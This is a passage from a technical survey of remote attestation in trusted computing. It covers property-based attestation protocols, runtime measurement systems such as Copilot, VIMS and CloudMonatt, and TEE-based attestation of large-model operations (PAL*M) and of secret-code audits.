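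| Revoked value | G | G^3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 1 (match) |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

The work grows in proportion to the length of the list, because the host has to compute and send a separate D for each entry. With the 1,632-bit prime that Chen and colleagues suggest, each D is 204 bytes. In the earlier example of 20 optional patches, half of the million or so configurations would lack any given patch. If that patch fixed a serious flaw and the certifier had certified every configuration, the D values for a single check would total about 107 MB.

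The list can be public, or the platform and verifier can negotiate it. A verifier who chooses the list can test for a configuration by including it and checking whether D equals 1. The platform could refuse any list that the certifier hasn't published.

That precaution isn't enough for the protocol as printed, because the host uses the same β for the whole list. If the list contains only 4 and 6, neither entry matches, and the verifier receives D = 6 and D = 4. Raising the revoked value by one multiplies D by the same factor, g^β, each time. Going from 4 to 6 takes two steps and multiplies D by 16 (6 · 16 = 96, which is 4 mod 23), so each step multiplies it by 4. For the unlisted value 5, D would be 6 · 4 = 24, which is 1 mod 23, so the verifier has found the configuration without asking about it. The same calculation works with full-sized numbers, so any list with two different entries lets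 the verifier test as many guesses as it likes. Using a fresh β for each entry would prevent this.

### Attestation without a certifier

Two parties may prefer to decide for themselves which configurations they trust. In the 2008 variant by Chen and colleagues, the two parties first agree on a list of acceptable configurations, and the platform then proves that its own configuration is on the list.

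The TPM makes and signs the same kind of commitment as before. The host divides C by g^cs_j for each configuration on the list and treats the results, which are the G values from the revocation example, as public keys. For the platform's real configuration, the result is h^r, and the host knows r. It doesn't know the corresponding exponent for any other entry and, with realistic numbers, can't feasibly compute one. The host uses r to make a ring signature, which shows that the signer holds the private key for one of several public keys without showing which.

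The extra work for the TPM is small and doesn't depend on the length of the list. The signature grows with the list, and at the suggested sizes takes about 20 kB for 1,000 configurations. Chen and colleagues proved that a single run hides the configuration even from an adversary with unlimited computing power, but several runs together may expose it. If a platform passes with the list {A, B, C} and then with {C, D, E}, it must be running C. The researchers recommend a privacy policy on the platform to prevent this, and advise against very short lists because the verifier could easily guess the configuration.

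Somebody still has to decide which configurations belong on the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two parties may be unable to judge this themselves and have to rely on others. But each party can choose its own adviser, so the protocol doesn't need one authority that everybody trusts.

### The certifier's burden

With property certificates, the certifier evaluates configurations so that the verifier doesn't have to. Many verifiers can share one evaluation, but the certifier still has just as many configurations to evaluate. Poritz and colleagues also allow certificates for individual components. These reduce the work but, like Terra's vendor certificates for optional patches, rely on the assumption that a system built from safe components is itself safe. If a certifier evaluated only mainstream systems, users of an obscure Linux distribution would be no better off than under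 binary attestation.

A certificate is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. Sadeghi and Stüble left the evaluation method outside the scope of their paper, but suggested something similar to the Common Criteria. Chen and colleagues add that evaluators are usually liable only for intentional misbehaviour, not for weaknesses they failed to detect. A bank that relies on a certificate from an honest but careless evaluator may therefore have to bear the loss itself.

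Hiding the configuration also makes such mistakes harder to trace, because the bank doesn't know which evaluation was at fault. Sadeghi and Stüble describe an earlier proposal by Kursawe and Stüble in which the platform encrypts its configuration so that only a third party can read it. If the bank and a customer later disagree about what software the customer was using, the third party can decrypt the record. However, the bank can't check the property at the time of the transaction, a shortcoming the later proofs were meant to fix.

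### Prototypes and feasibility studies

*A Practical Approach for Establishing Trust Relationships between Remote Platforms*, by Dietrich, Pirker and colleagues, describes a working system from Graz University of Technology that places one attestation proxy in front of a client application and another in front of a server. The proxies exchange quotes and logs, and open the connection only if each accepts the other's configuration. Existing programs, such as a web browser connecting to a bank, can use the system without modification. But the proxies' policies consist of permitted hardware and software configurations, so the system still performs binary attestation rather than property-based attestation.

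The Graz group also extended the measurements to Java programs. It decided not to measure configuration files, because two files with the same effect can have different hashes if they are formatted differently. The attestation therefore left out the Java security policy, which determines what programs are allowed to do.

Cebrián Benito's master's thesis, *Analysis and evaluation of property-based NAC policies within the context of TNC* (2009), examined whether a company could use properties to decide which devices to admit to its network. It compared three designs within Trusted Network Connect, the Trusted Computing Group's architecture for this purpose. Two of them use a third party, and need extra software to translate configurations into properties and an interface to reach it. The design without a third party seemed the most promising to him because it was flexible and fitted easily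 into the existing architecture, but it takes the property data directly from the device, where an attacker could have altered it.

Cebrián Benito also drew up a sample catalogue of properties. Some are easy to check, such as whether a firewall is in use or the telnet port is open, but others, such as "virus free" and "compliant with the law", are much harder. He concluded that property-based policies were a good approach in principle, but that a complete catalogue would be difficult to define and each property would need its own procedure, some of them complex.

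Nagarajan, Varadharajan and colleagues (2009) reviewed the existing mechanisms for property-based attestation in *Property based attestation and trusted computing* and listed challenges that limited their use in real systems. Nagarajan and Varadharajan later argued, in *Modelling Dynamic Trust with Property Based Attestation in Trusted Platforms*, that attested properties can remain ambiguous even when the measurement process is trustworthy, so a verifier can be less confident in them.

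## Measuring properties of running systems and workloads

Neither property certificates nor the load-time hashes they rely on show whether an attacker has taken over a program since it started. The alternative is to inspect the software while it runs. A trusted component, the measurer, reads the software's memory or monitors its behavior, and records the result. The platform signs this evidence with a key that the inspected software can't access. The verifier, or a specialist it relies on, then decides whether the evidence shows that the software has the property.

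### Five principles, applied to Copilot

Coker, Guttman and colleagues (2008), in *Attestation*, proposed five principles for designing such systems:

1. **Fresh information.** The evidence should reflect the running system as well as the files on disk.
2. **Comprehensive information.** Measurement tools should be able to reach the platform's full internal state.
3. **Constrained disclosure.** The platform should control which measurements each verifier receives.
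4. **Semantic explicitness.** Each attestation should have a stated meaning, so that a verifier can draw logical conclusions from several of them together.
5. **Trustworthy mechanism.** The verifier should receive evidence that the attestation mechanism itself is reliable.

The second and third principles are in tension. Coker and colleagues suggest using a proxy that both sides partly trust, similar to IBM's verification proxy. An antivirus company could act as the proxy between a customer and an internet provider.

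Plain hashing can't satisfy the first two principles, because a program's data changes as it runs and there is no fixed value to compare it with. The measurer has to interpret the structure of what it reads. It also needs access to the platform's state, but the platform must not be able to alter the measurer, so the two have to be separated by a virtual machine or by hardware. That separation must itself be attested, and the chain of attestation has to end in a component simple enough that hashing it at startup is sufficient. In 2008 the researchers knew of no hypervisor (another name for a virtual machine monitor) that was both secure enough for this role and capable enough to be useful.

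In a longer report with the same title, Guttman, Herzog and colleagues (2008) assess several existing systems. One is Copilot, an expansion card that looks for rootkits (malware that hides inside the operating system). The card reads the computer's main memory directly, periodically hashes important parts of the Linux kernel, and compares the hashes with known values. It reports over its own cable to a second machine, where a person decides what to do about any change.

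Copilot does well on freshness and on trustworthiness, since it runs on separate hardware. Its information is not comprehensive, because it omits the kernel's dynamic data and can't read the processor's registers, so it can't connect its measurements to what the processor is running. It may also measure memory halfway through an update. Disclosure is not constrained, because the platform can't control what the single verifier at the other end of the cable receives. A changed hash shows that something in the kernel is different, but not what the difference means.

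### Two papers from the TRUST conferences

The field gained its own conference series, TRUST, in March 2008, when the first conference took place in Villach, Austria. The founding papers on property-based attestation appeared elsewhere. The second conference took place in Oxford in April 2009, and its proceedings, *Trusted Computing* (2009), edited by Chen, Mitchell and Martin, include two papers on attesting the behaviour of running software.

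*Measuring Semantic Integrity for Remote Attestation*, by Baiardi, Cilea and colleagues, describes VIMS, a system that helps a company's server decide whether to let a remote computer connect. The computer runs two virtual machines. One runs the user's software, and the other reads the first one's memory and reports to the server, which chooses the checks and how often to run them.

Some checks compare hashes of things that should never change, such as the kernel's code and its table of system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system). Others test whether a program's data meets conditions that hold in any program that nobody has attacked. For critical programs, a tool analyses the source code in advance to work out which system calls the program can make, and VIMS also compares the actual sequence of calls with this profile. If an attacker hijacks the program and makes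 it do something outside the profile, VIMS can detect this even when the code in memory still has the right hash.

The profile deliberately errs on the side of allowing too much, so an intact program never sets off an alarm, but an attacker who can do damage with permitted calls alone goes unnoticed. In a test with a VPN client, checking the hashes every two seconds and monitoring the system calls added less than 15% overhead in the worst case. The published tests measure speed, not how many attacks the checks catch. The verifier also has to assume that nobody alters memory through the kind of direct hardware access that Copilot's card uses.

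The second paper, by Nauman, Alam and colleagues, is about usage control, which governs what happens to data after its owner has released it. In one example, a person in the public relations office may play a media file once, for two minutes, and the system must log each use. The paper uses the UCON model, which expresses such rules through attributes of users and files. These attributes can change as someone uses the file.

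A small monitor inside the usage-control software logs every change to an attribute. It extends a PCR with a hash of the log entry and then with a hash of the procedure that made the change:

new PCR value = H(H(old PCR value ‖ H(entry)) ‖ H(procedure))

The verifier checks the log against the TPM's quote, as it would a boot log, and then compares each entry with a list of every change its own policy permits. Suppose an attribute can be 1, 2 or 3, users may access a file only if their value is higher than the file's, and each access raises the file's value by one. The policy then permits only three combinations of user and file values: (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2). If the log shows that a user with value 1 raised a file's value, the entry matches none of these and the verifier rejects the platform.

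A second log records the access rights the software has granted. If one user may read file A and write to file B, information could flow from A to B, and the verifier checks whether its policy allows that. This check covers possible flows rather than actual copying, and it doesn't cover hidden channels.

No procedure can decide in general what a UCON policy might eventually permit, so the researchers consider only simpler policies, with finitely many attribute values and limits on creating new objects. They describe the method without reporting a prototype or timings. They present it as building on the Java virtual machine of Haldar and colleagues, which a verifier had to trust to enforce policies correctly. The verifier must also trust the researchers' own monitor, and checks its hash in the ordinary way. The researchers also want a formal proof that the monitor works correctly, which they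 consider feasible because it is small.

### CloudMonatt: the health of a rented virtual machine

Cloud customers particularly need outside measurement because they can inspect the virtual machine they rent, but not the server it runs on or other customers' virtual machines on that server. Zhang and Lee designed *CloudMonatt* (2015), which lets a customer ask about a named security property at launch, at any time afterwards, or at regular intervals.

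The request goes to the cloud's controller, which tracks where the virtual machine is running, and then to an attestation server. The attestation server translates the property into a list of measurements, requests them from the virtual machine's host, and interprets the results. The customer receives a signed report on the property. The host signs its measurements with a new key each time, because a permanent key could help an attacker learn which server runs a particular customer's virtual machine.

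Zhang and Lee worked out the translation for four properties:

| Property | Measurement | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity at startup | Hashes of the host's software and the virtual machine's image | A hash differs from the known value |
| Integrity at run time | List of running tasks, read from outside the virtual machine | The machine's own operating system omits a task |
| No leak through processor timing | Lengths of the machine's turns on the processor, counted in 30 ranges of 1 millisecond | Two peaks in the distribution instead of one |
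| Processor availability | The machine's running time as a share of real time | A very small share |

The third property concerns covert channels, which carry information through means not intended for communication. A malicious program in a customer's virtual machine can hold the processor for a long time to send a 1 and a short time to send a 0. Another virtual machine on the same processor can tell the two apart by how long it has to wait. The researchers' version leaked 200 bits per second. An ordinary virtual machine typically uses its full turn of 30 milliseconds, so the distribution of its running times has a single peak, while a machine sending these signals produces two. Detecting other covert channels requires different measurements.

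For the fourth property, they built an attack that exploits the scheduler to take processor time from a neighbouring virtual machine. It made the victim's programs run more than ten times slower, while an ordinary busy neighbour only doubled their running time. The measurement would detect such an attack, but an idle virtual machine also uses a very small share of the processor. The attestation server therefore needs information showing that the machine had work to do before it can conclude that someone is starving the machine.

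The prototype ran on OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, with a software emulator in place of the proposed security hardware. Attestation added about 20% to the time it took to launch a virtual machine. Checking processor use every five seconds caused no visible slowdown, because the monitor takes this measurement when the server is already switching between virtual machines. After a bad result, the controller can shut down the virtual machine, suspend it, or move it to another server.

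In this design the customer trusts the cloud provider, including the controller and the attestation server. On the host, the customer must trust the security hardware and the monitoring tools, some of which run in the hypervisor.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the need to trust the hypervisor. It is an area of memory that the hardware isolates and whose contents the hardware can attest. Software outside the TEE, including the operating system and the hypervisor, can't directly read or change what is inside. Intel's SGX isolates part of an application, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate an entire virtual machine.

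The hardware hashes the code it loads into the TEE and signs a report containing this hash. The report also has a field that the program can fill with its own data. A measurer can therefore run a check inside the TEE and put the result in this field. The signature ties the result to the exact program that produced it, so the measurer can attest a single computation instead of the state of a whole machine.

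### PAL\*M: attesting operations on large models

Laminator (2024) applied this method to machine learning. It ran operations such as training inside an SGX enclave, hashed their inputs and outputs, and returned the hashes in a signed quote. It worked for classifiers that run on an ordinary processor, but large language models need graphics processors (GPUs), and their training data often doesn't fit in protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to these models, using a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with a protected mode and its own attestation.

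Each property in PAL\*M is a relation between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For fine-tuning, the property is that a particular tuned model came from fine-tuning a particular original model with its tokenizer (which turns text into numbers), using a particular dataset and training settings. Other operations include preparing a dataset, training a model from scratch, testing a model on a benchmark, and answering a prompt.

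An initiator requests the operation and supplies a challenge, such as a random number or a timestamp. Code inside the TEE hashes the inputs, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The signed quote covers the name of the operation, the challenge, both sets of hashes and the identity of the measuring code. If the operation uses the GPU, attestation evidence from the GPU accompanies these. The initiator can pass the quote to any number of verifiers, who compare the hashes with reference values from an authority they trust and don't need to see the model or the dataset.

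When a dataset stays on disk, the host could alter a record after the measurer has hashed the file but before training uses it, so PAL\*M hashes each record when reading it. Training reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different value every time. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a large prime. If three records give 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 in any order. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so the host can't swap two records unnoticed. The method requires the operation to read every record exactly once.

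Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host's software, its disk and the network. They trust the processor and the GPU, and exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use. They used Tamarin, a tool for checking protocols, to show that this attacker can't forge or replay an attestation in their formal model.

The running times below are for the same TDX machine without and with PAL\*M. Datasets stay on disk. All rows except the first two use the model Llama-3.1-8B.

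| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics of a dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Testing on the MMLU benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Single answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The paper's own percentages are lower because they express the extra time as a share of the total. For instance, they are 66% for the single answer and about 11% for the chat session. Hashing took 27 seconds for the single answer and 28 seconds for the whole session, so attesting a long conversation takes little longer than attesting one reply. For datasets, the extra time depends on the number of records, at about 2.5 milliseconds each. If the dataset fits in protected memory, PAL\*M can use an ordinary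 hash, and computing the statistics adds almost no time.

A quote for a benchmark test establishes that a particular model got a certain score on a certain set of questions. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a regulator who wants to know whether a model gives safe medical advice would still have to judge how well the score measures that. A quote for training ties a model to a dataset's hash, but someone has to examine the dataset to know whether it contains errors or private information. Model owners could also run an operation many times and publish only the result they like. For single answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers issue challenges that expire or require attestations of whole sessions.

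### Attestable Audit: checking code that stays secret

When a company keeps its software secret, customers can't examine the program behind a hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes examining the source code inside a TEE and publishing only the results.

The developer gives the auditing program the source code, the build settings and, if needed, supporting material such as a formal proof. These inputs remain private, but the audit's settings, such as the rules it applies, are public. The auditing program may run automatic code analysis, test the code with many unusual inputs, check a proof, or have an AI model review the code. The signed report contains hashes of the private inputs, the public settings and the verdicts.

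The verifier must then connect this report to the program that is actually running:

1. The platform attests the hash of the running program.
2. A report from a separate build program, also running in a TEE, shows that source code with hash *h* produces a program with that hash. Hugenroth and colleagues introduced this technique, called attestable build, in 2025.
3. The audit report shows that source code with the same hash *h*, and the same build settings, received the stated verdicts.

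This design protects against a dishonest developer who forges reports or combines an audit of one program with a build of another. It also protects the source code from a curious verifier. The build program and the auditor must both be open to public inspection; otherwise the verifier would have to trust whoever supplied them. The auditor plays the role that the certifier has in property-based attestation. The TEE's signature shows that a known auditing program ran on this code and gave this result, whereas a verifier who relies on a certifier's signature has no proof that any examination took place.

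The strength of the result depends on the audit. If the auditor checks a formal proof, the verdict means that the theorem holds under the stated assumptions. If it tests the program with unusual inputs, the verdict means only that no failure occurred during that test. The developer may also have run many audits and disclosed only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which audits they require. Like a boot measurement, this evidence describes the program as loaded and can't reveal a later break-in.

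Inside an SGX enclave, Imamura's prototype runs a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems in Python code. It produces the signed audit report but doesn't implement the rest of the chain, and the paper gives no timings.

Physical attacks are outside the threat model here, as in PAL\*M, although in both systems the party with a reason to cheat may own the hardware. The TEE.fail attack extracts the signing keys of current TEEs by intercepting traffic on the memory bus, with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge reports. Imamura therefore recommends running the build program and the auditor on the machines of a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider whose data centres neither side can enter.
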